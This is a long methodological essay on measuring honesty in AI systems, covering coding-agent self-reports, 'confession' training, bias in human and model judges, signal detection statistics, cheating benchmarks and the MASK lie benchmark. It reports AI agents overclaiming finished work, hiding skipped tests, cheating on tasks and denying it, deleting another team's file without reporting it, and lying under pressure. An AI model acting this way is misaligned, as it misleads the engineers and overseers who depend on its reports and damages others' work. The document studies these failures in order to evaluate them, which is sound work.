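The injection experiments suggest that an argument that Herrewijnen and colleagues endorse is too strong as a general rule. According to this argument, a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer and has no access to information about that process, so the explanation is unlikely to come from genuine introspection. The experiments don't show that a particular explanation comes from introspection, because a model that can sometimes detect a planted concept may still answer most questions about itself from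 what it has read. A planted state also differs from anything that arises in ordinary use. Kaiser and Enderby note that a system could monitor itself accurately without experiencing anything.

Researchers can catch a faulty introspection test by including trials in which they plant no thought in the model. If the model still reports an unusual thought, its report is a guess or a response to what the researchers seem to want to hear.

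### Asking for a separate report

A coding agent's final message is supposed to tell the user what happened, and in training it also has to earn a good score. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim partly because graders who see only the message may score one that admits a gap lower than one that claims the work is complete. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that merely looked successful.

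One remedy is to grade the model's answer and its self-report separately. In December 2025, OpenAI described a training method called "confessions", in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. The grader rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the main answer's score, so there is less incentive to hide a fault. Because training rewards these admissions, they are not evidence of a candid character, but they can still be accurate.

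The method depends on the grader being able to tell an honest confession from a false one, so in practice the grader needs the logs or other reliable evidence. The model also can't confess to something it does not represent, such as a folder of tests skipped without warning because of a settings file. For a question like Dawkins's, which can't be answered from logs, the only answer a grader could reward is the one the developer thought appropriate.

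Results from a related remedy are a reason for caution. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In 48.4% of their incomplete reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models still explicitly claimed to have read everything. In 93.6%, they either made that claim or didn't disclose the gap. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how these models would have done without it. But a model that learns to admit a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

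An engineer can't retrain her agent, but she can ask it for a second report in a fixed form, with one line for each test file stating whether the file ran and what it returned. Asking is not enough by itself, because the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study were also told to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and most of those whose reviews had gaps still gave misleading accounts. The fixed form helps because it has no place for a green tick, and a short script can compare every line with the logs.

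### What remains of Example A

The conversation record shows that Dawkins asked for sonnets and Claude wrote them, but it can't confirm anything Claude wrote about its inner life.

Researchers could partly test the word "engaging" against Claude's behaviour. They could ask Claude to describe dull and interesting conversations, and also let it choose whether to continue each one or move on to something else. If it continued the conversations it had called engaging and left the others, the word would describe a real difference in how it responds to conversations. If its choices were unrelated to its descriptions, the word would look like politeness. The test would be inconclusive if Claude stayed in every conversation, which a model trained to be helpful might do.

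A researcher could test Claude's professed uncertainty by putting Dawkins's question to many fresh copies of the same model, some after a friendly day of poetry and some after an hour of correcting invoices, while varying which answer the prompt suggests. If Claude professed ignorance only to people who seemed to hope for a thoughtful machine, that would count heavily against its sincerity. If it professed ignorance every time, the answer would at least be stable, though its training could explain that.

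Anthropic can measure Claude's activations, so it could go further and train a classifier to test whether Claude represents "I might have no inner life" as true. The classifier would learn from questions with known answers, such as ones about bruises and pheromones, and the researchers would have to assume that it works equally well for questions about experience. They would normally check that assumption by testing the classifier on questions about experience whose answers are known, but there are no such questions for AI systems.

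None of this would settle whether the conversation felt like anything to Claude. Even concept injection doesn't help, because it relies on researchers knowing what they have planted. They can plant the concept of pleasure and see whether Claude reports it, but they can't tell whether they have also planted pleasure itself.

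## Measuring how far wording moves your judges

An evaluator can check most of what a coding agent says about its tests against logs, so the agent's reports are good material for an experiment on how wording affects judges. Once the evaluator knows which reports are honest, they can write a plain and a polished version of each, show every judge one of the two, and compare the verdicts.

### Choosing the statements

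Suppose the evaluator collects 40 short reports from past jobs, 20 honest and 20 dishonest. She can't sort them from the test results alone, because a report is dishonest only if the agent had the right information and reported something else. For example, a transcript might show that the agent received five failures and reported two. She leaves out reports that are inaccurate but sincere.

Each judge reads all 40 reports, half in plain wording and half in polished wording. A second group of judges reads the opposite version of each report. You can then compare the two versions of every report without any judge reading the same claim twice, which matters because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

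Honest and dishonest reports each need a plain and a polished version. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested AI judges that pick the better of two answers, including decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the worse answer carried an invented citation, a typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When the better answer carried it, accuracy fell to 41%. The models had become warier of citations, not better at judging answers. An evaluator who polished only the dishonest reports could likewise mistake her judges' dislike of polished writing for skill at catching lies.

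Judges also need some basis for telling honest reports from dishonest ones. If nobody could tell them apart without the logs, the experiment can measure only how readily judges believe the reports. If her judges normally see a job description or part of a log, she should supply it in the experiment too.

### Writing the two versions

The evaluator has to fix Example B before using it in this experiment, because its polished version adds a claim about motive. The evaluator can add that claim to the plain version or cut it from the polished one. A polished version without the claim could be "Every test had its turn, and two of them failed." This is safer than "two fell short", which might suggest that the tests failed narrowly.

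People can write such pairs, but slowly. A writer who knows which reports are dishonest may make them sound shifty, so writers should not know which ones are.

Language models are faster, but they change more than they should. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' revisions of 86 student essays from 2021 with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when told to correct grammar or make minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked for a grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models had received an expert's feedback on each essay, which probably encouraged some of the larger changes.

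*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked only to polish a paragraph from a scientific paper added no unsupported qualifications beyond those in the original. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic did add them when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph. The evaluator should therefore ask only for a change of style and not mention checking the facts.

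A model may still make a claim sound more certain when paraphrasing it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their tasks, most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases that changed the certainty only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

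Rewriting a report twice removes some side effects of rewriting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for testing reward models. Here, a model polishes the original report and then turns the polished version back into plain prose. The evaluator discards the original and compares the two rewrites. If the model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both versions have corrected spelling. Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites wrongly suggested that the reward model disliked opening vowels, while the double rewrite put the effect near zero.

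The method works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. If a model adds confidence when it polishes and removes it when it simplifies, the versions will still differ in confidence.

### Checking that the claims survived

Someone therefore has to compare the versions claim by claim. Liao and colleagues listed the claims in each original and marked each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. The evaluator can do the same, then reread the polished version for claims that the plain one lacks. Any pair with a changed claim is sent back to be corrected.

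She should also test her checkers by planting changes, such as replacing "two failed" with "only two failed". When Liao and colleagues tested their automated checker this way, it flagged 97% of the planted unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences.

Certainty is worth checking separately. Belem and colleagues had a model decide which of the two texts, labelled A and B, sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. They then swapped the order and asked again, counting contradictory answers as a tie. The model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. Both correlations are too low for an evaluator to rely on a single checker, whether model or human.

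Even specialists disagree about whether rewording has changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four language researchers checked 282 rewritten claims and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones were not. Dropping any pair that even one checker objects to is the cautious choice.

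In the same paper, Wu and colleagues had 11 models decide whether a table or figure supported a claim. General polishing had little effect on the verdicts. A cautious rewrite, which might turn "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%", made all 11 models more likely to call a claim supported, whether it was true or false. This is partly reasonable, since a vaguer claim is easier to support. But if such hedges were added to the polished reports, the evaluator would mistake an effect of content for an effect of style.

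### What to tell the judges and what to ask

If the evaluator doesn't tell judges who wrote the reports, they will guess, and the wording may affect their guess. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe a similar problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, where people who read that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is. A judge might likewise assume that a polished report came from a person or a more advanced agent. Engineers know that their coding agent is an AI, so the evaluator should state on every report that an AI wrote it. To learn whether knowing this changes the effect of polish, she can leave the statement out for a randomly chosen group of judges.

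If the judges are AI systems, their explanations won't reveal whether an answer's label affected their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, but never mentioned the labels in their justifications.

The main question should be a yes-or-no question about whether the agent is honestly reporting what it knew. Separate questions can cover whether the report matches what happened and how much the judge likes the agent. If polish raises sincerity ratings but not accuracy ratings, judges may think the agent means well but makes mistakes. If it raises liking most, the honesty verdicts may come from a general good impression. Ideally, different judges should answer each question, since someone who has just praised an agent may be reluctant to call it a liar.

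### Discrimination and bias

*Discrimination* is a judge's ability to tell honest from dishonest statements, and *bias* is the judge's overall readiness to answer "honest". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates them with two numbers. H is the share of honest statements judged honest, and F is the share of dishonest statements judged honest:

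d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means judges cannot tell the two kinds of statement apart. A negative c means they lean towards answering "honest". The judges in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review had a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18.

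Here are some invented results for the experiment:

| Wording | H | F | Verdicts that were right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Polished | 85% | 68% | 58.5% | 0.57 | −0.75 |

Polish made judges much more willing to call a report honest, but hardly better at telling honest reports from dishonest ones. They accepted 85% of honest reports, up from 70%, and 68% of dishonest ones, up from 50%. A verdict of "honest" also became weaker evidence that a report was honest, as its likelihood ratio fell from 1.4 (70/50) to 1.25 (85/68).

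The share of correct verdicts can hide this. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, warns that when honest and dishonest messages are unequal in number, this share reflects both the judges' ability and their readiness to believe. If four in five of the reports had been honest, the same judges would have judged 66% of plain reports and 74% of polished ones correctly, and polish would have seemed to make them better judges.

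The formulas fail when a share is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix, used in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, is to add 0.5 to the number of "honest" verdicts and 1 to the number of statements before dividing. A judge who believed all ten honest reports would then have an H of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

You can't use Example A to estimate H or F, because nobody knows whether Claude's answer was honest. Testing Gleick's guess on it would show whether "genuinely" and "honestly" make people more likely to believe the answer, but not whether that belief is deserved.

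### How many judgements

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of dishonest reports judged honest. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the experiment will detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The formula gives about 385 independent judgements per condition.

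Verdicts from the same judge are not independent, because some judges are more trusting than others. If each judge gives ten verdicts and these correlate at 0.1, the evaluator multiplies the number needed for independent verdicts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 730 verdicts, or 73 judges. In the design above, each judge gives ten verdicts on dishonest reports in each wording, so 74 judges, 37 in each group, would be enough. The figure of 730 is cautious because the same people judge both wordings, which cancels out much of the difference between trusting and suspicious judges.

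With 385 independent judgements behind each of the four percentages in the invented results, you could measure a large change in bias (c) but not a small change in discrimination (d′). The 95% interval for the change in c would run from about −0.63 to −0.35. For d′ it would run from about −0.23 to +0.32, so polish might have made the judges noticeably worse or better at discriminating. Halving that interval would take four times as many judgements.

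### When one sentence drives the result

The calculation so far leaves out how much the effect of polish varies between reports. Suppose polish raises F by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across reports. With 20 dishonest reports, the choice of reports alone adds a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, however many people judge them. With the 74 judges, power falls to about two-thirds. If the evaluator doubles the pool to 40 dishonest reports and shows each judge half of it, power returns to just over 80% with no extra judgements.

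Methodologists disagree about how many items an experiment needs. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should sample items by the same criteria they use to sample participants. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which small effects may need more than 100 items, and suggests giving each participant only some of them to limit fatigue. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) replies that five to ten well-chosen items can be plenty, because items mainly serve to show that an effect has the supposed cause. The right number depends on the question. Ten carefully chosen pairs could show that polish can sway judges, but an evaluator who wants to know how far it sways them across her agent's reports needs a larger, random sample of those reports.

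Simonsohn also recommends plotting each item's effect beside the spread that chance would produce. He and two colleagues reanalysed an experiment on whether people think it more acceptable to reveal a secret wrong if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 pairs of stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and readers may have wanted to reveal the secret to help him. In the evaluator's experiment, the green-tick sentence could similarly account for most of the rise in F, in which case she would have learned only about the effect of that one joke.

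A mixed model, a regression that lets judges and reports differ from one another, can analyse everything together:

z(P) = a + b₁h + b₂p + b₃hp + judge + report

P is the probability of an "honest" verdict, h is ½ for an honest report and −½ for a dishonest one, and p is 1 for polished wording and 0 for plain. With this coding, b₂ is the increase in readiness to say "honest" due to polish, about 0.49 in the invented results, and b₃ is the change in d′, about 0.04. The evaluator should also let the effect of polish vary between judges, because it may win over some and annoy others, as fluent writing did in South Korea. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) provides code for such models, and *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* explains how to use simulation to choose the numbers of people and items.

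The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. In the first study in *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the results supported the hypotheses when the researchers averaged over speakers, but not when they used a mixed model. Later studies with more powerful designs supported the hypotheses again, so the first result wasn't false, even though it depended on the analysis.

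### When judges guess the purpose

A judge who reads a plain report, then a witty one, then another plain one may work out what the experiment is about. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson ran experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some of them what the researchers expected to find did not alter the results. That is reassuring, but the experiments were about politics, and judges of style may react differently, as the readers of rhyming proverbs did once they were cautioned.

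The evaluator can ask judges at the end what they thought she was testing, though the question may suggest the idea to them. A better safeguard is to give some judges only plain reports and others only polished ones. This needs more people, because differences in how trusting the judges are no longer cancel out, but it is closer to ordinary work, in which an engineer reads one agent's style all day. If polish has a similar effect whether judges see both styles or only one, the contrast between neighbouring reports probably did not cause it.

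### Running it on model judges

You can also use the same reports to test a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Model judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the text is identical, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when the wording changes and 4% when the same text is repeated, the wording accounts for about eight percentage points.

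Their largest effect came from emotional tone. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which is a fair reason to mark them down. Nobody had checked these rewrites as carefully as described above.

Evaluators need to control for formatting as well as wording. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content written using formatting marks, such as those for headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Evaluators should therefore remove formatting from both versions, and should not use model judges to predict how polish will affect people.

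## Scoring honesty without scoring style

An evaluator who finds that polish sways her judges can correct their verdicts or choose a score that depends less on how people react to the prose. A script can count what a model did without anyone reading its report, while any phrase in an answer can influence a judge who rates how honest it seems.

### Counting what the model did

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report,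 and even a polished closing message would not have undone the deletion.

The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Small differences mean little because each model made only five attempts at each variant of a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers most of the gap between Astra and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%.

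Cheating and lying about cheating are separate behaviours. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

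A score for honesty therefore also needs to count how often the agent disclosed what it had done. Suppose agent X cheats in 20 of 100 jobs and admits it in 18 of them, while agent Y cheats in 5 of 100 and never admits it. Y scores better if we count only cheating. But X hid cheating in only 2 of the 82 reports where it admitted nothing, compared with 5 of 100 for Y, so X is less likely to mislead an engineer who relies on the reports.

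Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and their answer can depend on how closely they look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits may have covered different models and conditions, but the size of the gap suggests they missed a lot of cheating.

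*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in coding tasks so that software can record whether an agent used one. This avoids much of the problem of scoring style because nobody has to interpret a transcript, but it would miss cheats that the designers hadn't planned for.

If a model judge has to read transcripts, the wording of the agent's running commentary can still influence its verdict. An agent that writes "clearing a stale file nobody needs" before deleting the file is justifying its own action. To avoid this, the evaluator can give the judge only the task, the commands and their results.

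### Comparing belief with statement

An agent that never cheats at its tasks may still say things it believes are false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by finding out what a model believes and then giving it a reason to say something else. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true.

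Each of their 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Testing a model on one item takes four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that makes a false answer tempting. To invent an example, it might ask for a press release on behalf of an official who has boasted that poverty is almost gone.
2. Separately, they ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
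3. A judge model reads each response and extracts the answer it commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, while "some people say" does not.
4. A program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied. If the model committed to nothing under pressure, it has evaded.

The researchers skip the second step for just over a quarter of the items, because the prompt supplies the fact. Those items resemble Example B, where the agent already has the test results and only needs to report them.

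The judge model identifies what an answer commits to rather than rating how honest it seems, so polished style has less chance to influence the result. It still makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

The benchmark's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of items on which the model did not lie. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's figures, excludes evasions and missing beliefs.

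| Model | Honest | Lied | Honesty score | Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gets the best honesty score of the four, but it gave an explicitly honest answer to only about one item in seven. It rarely lied because it usually evaded or had no consistent belief to contradict. A model that hedged every answer would score 100%. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one reader proposed comparing honest answers with lies and leaving out evasions, because evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. That stops a model from raising its score by evading, but it also gives no credit for an appropriate refusal. Publishing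 the shares of honest answers, lies and evasions is better.

Missing beliefs also complicate the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. The amount of computation used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. When Ren and colleagues excluded items on which a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty weakened. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the correlation disappeared.

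The ten-run test also catches lies that a single run misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items in a single run, but on 42.1% at least once in ten runs. A user who asks only once may see an honest answer from a model that would have lied on another try.

### Newer scores

Some later models do much better. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished items, is about 96%. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95%, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But about 25% to 35% of each model's responses were evasive or showed no belief, and these count toward the score. A model that scored 96% may therefore have been explicitly honest on only 61% to 71% of the items.

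*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports full benchmark runs on seven newer models. Most were about as honest as the original trend predicted, or less honest. Two were far more honest than predicted and also among the most accurate, so greater capability doesn't have to come with more lying.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying, which the company measured with MASK's 1,000 public questions. A developer that trains for honesty and tests on published questions needs to show that the improvement extends to questions the model has never seen, which is the purpose of Scale Labs' private set. Scores are hard to compare over time because xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* list a version called MASK-Rectified instead.

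xAI has also used MASK to set a limit for releasing models. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the limit was a lying rate of 50%, and the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. That is a weak excuse, since anyone who gives a coding agent a long job depends on its account of what it did.

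### What MASK leaves out

MASK detects false statements but not misleading omissions. The write-ups in which Epoch AI's agents left out their repeated reruns might therefore have passed. MASK also deliberately puts models under strong pressure, so a lying rate of 40% on it doesn't mean that a model lies in 40% of ordinary conversations.

Some prompts ask a model to write disinformation for somebody else, which raises the role-play problem again. Developers should still worry about a model that complies, but a low score could reflect obedience more than a readiness to lie when speaking for itself.

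In MASK, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure. If training has taught it to give the same false answer in every setting, MASK will record that answer as its belief. Ren and colleagues checked their verdicts by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside the original role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This offers some reassurance, but the check relies on self-reports from a model that had just lied on many of the items.

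### Grading one claim at a time

MASK works on facts chosen in advance. To score a report that an agent has already written, an evaluator can split it into claims and grade each one. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, recommend this because of the halo effect, in which the good overall impression made by a fluent answer influences people's ratings of particular qualities such as truthfulness. Nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals nevertheless used rating scales to measure whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

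The grader would receive the three claims from the polished report in Example B as plain sentences, without the joke about the green tick. She would grade the two claims about the tests against the logs and mark the one about motive as unchecked.

To grade honesty rather than accuracy, a grader has to compare each claim with what the agent had seen. If an agent falsely says "I ran all the tests" and the transcript shows a warning about a missing folder, the claim is probably not sincere.

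If honesty is scored as the share of claims that are true, an agent can raise its score by adding trivial claims. A report with one true claim and one false one scores 50%. If the agent adds eight trivial truths, such as the name of the programming language, the score rises to 90% even though the false claim is still there. Polished answers may benefit from this because they tend to be longer. An evaluator can prevent it by fixing the questions beforehand: how many tests existed, how many ran, how many failed, and whether the agent changed any of them. The evaluator then records an omission for each question the report doesn't answer, however much else it contains.

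Wording can still affect the person who does the splitting. She might turn "I believe all the tests ran" into "all the tests ran", which makes an honest doubt look like a false claim if some tests didn't run. Comparing two people's lists can catch this too.

### Asking how honest an answer seems

The easiest method is to show a judge the whole answer and ask for a verdict or a rating, but it is also the method most affected by wording. Confident prose can hide errors from raters, and even a judge with no preference for polish may rate inconsistently. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they re-rated the same item shortly afterwards.

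In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several anonymous chatbots over three rounds. Evaluators often confused qualities they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers. Density may not be the only cause, since the scoring forms also changed between rounds and the evaluators may have been tired. Either way, an evaluator will probably judge her fiftieth long report less well than her first.

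An AI lie detector doesn't necessarily help people judge honesty. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 participants written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI classifier that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the accurate classifier more than the inaccurate one. But they departed further from a verdict the more confident it was, especially when the verdict was that the writer had lied. Their adjustments to the verdicts either worsened the classifier's results or made no difference.

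Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their own ability to spot lies, and also discuss the negative social consequences of calling someone a liar. The rating scale could also explain some of it. The classifier's verdicts ran from −50 for deceptive to 50 for truthful. If participants answered on the same scale, anyone who ignored the classifier and stayed near the middle would have differed most from its most confident verdicts. If participants also tended to believe people, the gap would be wider when the classifier judged a statement deceptive.

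The accounts came from humans, and people may find it less awkward to accuse a coding agent of lying. Still, an organisation that lets staff overrule an automatic check should record how often they clear a flagged report, how often they flag a cleared one, and how often they turn out to be right. If they mostly clear reports that turn out not to match the logs, their review is making the score less accurate.

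### Model judges

Model judges don't get tired, but arguments can change their ratings more than people's. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and 17 language models to rate possible answers to everyday questions from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). For example, they rated "the bedroom" as a place where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Some judges also saw a short argument by GPT-4o for or against the answer. The table shows how much the arguments changed the average rating on two sets of questions, one about social situations and one about general common sense.

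| Judges | Social: argument for | Social: argument against | General: argument for | General: argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.10 | −0.94 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| OpenAI models | +0.57 | −1.22 | +0.64 | −1.25 |
| Other models | +0.62 | −0.77 | +0.61 | −0.84 |

Supporting arguments moved the models far more than they moved people. Opposing arguments moved OpenAI's models the most. They moved the other models less than they moved people on the social questions, and slightly more on the general ones.

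The average effects on people were small because they combined two opposite reactions. A supporting argument raised people's ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered their ratings of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. The models rated both right and wrong answers more highly when they came with a supporting argument.

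These were judgements of plausibility, not honesty, and the models are now old. The arguments also added content, so the experiment doesn't show a preference for polished writing. It is still relevant to honesty scoring because a report can include arguments for its own honesty. "I would rather tell you this plainly than let a green tick flatter us both" is one such argument, and a model judge may accept it where a person would be wary. The evaluator can cut such sentences before the judge sees the report and grade the claim about motive separately.

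The effects of emotional tone and formatting described in the previous section are more direct evidence that style affects model judges. Palta and colleagues also cite research showing that language models can recognise and favour their own writing. GPT-4o had written the arguments, so they analysed OpenAI's models separately. For the same reason, an evaluator should avoid using a model to judge reports written by that model or a closely related one.

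### Adjusting for style

Sometimes an evaluator has only overall preferences, such as thousands of votes on which of two answers seems more honest. *Style control* is a statistical adjustment that estimates how the comparison would come out if the answers were equal in style:

P(A preferred) = σ(θA − θB + β(sA − sB))

Here θ is how honest a model's answers seem apart from their style. The style score, s, might combine the answer's length with its number of images and candour markers. β is how strongly style affects the judges, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability.

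Suppose judges prefer model A's answers 64% of the time. A scores one unit higher for style, and β is 0.4. The adjustment takes three steps:

- A win rate of 64% corresponds to a total of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.575.
- Style accounts for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 of that, which leaves 0.175.
- σ(0.175) is about 0.54, so A would win about 54% of the time if the styles were equal.

Adjusting for style removes most of A's lead over an even split, but the result depends entirely on β. If A's answers are always exactly one unit more polished than B's, it's impossible to tell from the votes how much of the lead comes from polish. An honesty advantage of 0.575 with no effect of style would produce the same 64% as an advantage of 0.175 with a β of 0.4. Separating the effects of honesty and style requires a style gap that varies between comparisons.

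Even then, β may be misleading if a model writes more elegantly on the questions it answers best. The paired reports from the previous section give a cleaner estimate. If judges choose between a plain and a polished version of the same claims, the θ terms cancel and only β remains. A β of 0.4 would mean they choose the polished version about 60% of the time.

A single β also describes the average judge, so it can be near zero when some judges favor polish and others dislike it. The evaluator can estimate a separate β for each judge if each has made enough comparisons.

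### When hedging is part of honesty

Hedging is harder to handle in style control because it is both a feature of style and a way of being honest. Suppose model A wins 64% of comparisons with model B because A's answers admit uncertainty, while B's present guesses as fact. If the style score counts hedges, the adjustment may cut A's win rate to 54%, removing credit for honesty. Counting length can do similar damage, because an admission such as "I did not open the last six files" makes a report longer as well as more honest.

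The style score should cover only features that can change while the claims stay the same. "Honestly" is such a feature, because deleting it leaves the claim intact. Deleting "I'm not sure" from "I'm not sure the last test ran" changes the claim, so hedges like this belong with the claims, where the evaluator can check whether they carry information.

Suppose two models each make 500 claims, mark 100 of them as uncertain, and are right 88% of the time overall. The first is right on about 60% of the claims it marked and 95% of the others, so readers can use its hedges to tell which claims are less reliable. The second is right 88% of the time in both groups, so its hedges don't help readers do this. A style score that only counted hedges would rate the two models the same.

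Style is sometimes hard to separate from content. In Example A, the evaluator can remove the candour marker "genuinely" from "I genuinely don't know with any certainty", but she has to keep the rest because it states a limit on Claude's knowledge. Reasonable people will also disagree about whether phrases such as "as far as I can tell" count as style. The evaluator should publish the list of features in the style score, along with the win rates before and after adjustment. If the ranking of two models depends on the adjustment, she should grade a sample of their answers claim by claim before announcing a winner.

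### Which method to use

An evaluator choosing between models should generally use the first method in the table that she can apply and afford.

| Method | How wording can still get in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count cheating and admissions of it | Through the agent's commentary, if a judge reads it | Building tasks with detectable cheats, or auditing transcripts |
| Compare belief with statement | Through hedges that turn lies into evasions | Writing realistic pressure prompts, then several model calls for each item |
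| Grade single claims | Through the person who splits and restates them | Skilled time on every report, plus access to records |
| Compare whole answers with style control | Through any feature missing from the style score | Many comparisons, plus an experiment to estimate β |
| Ask for an overall impression | Through everything | A few minutes or less for each answer |

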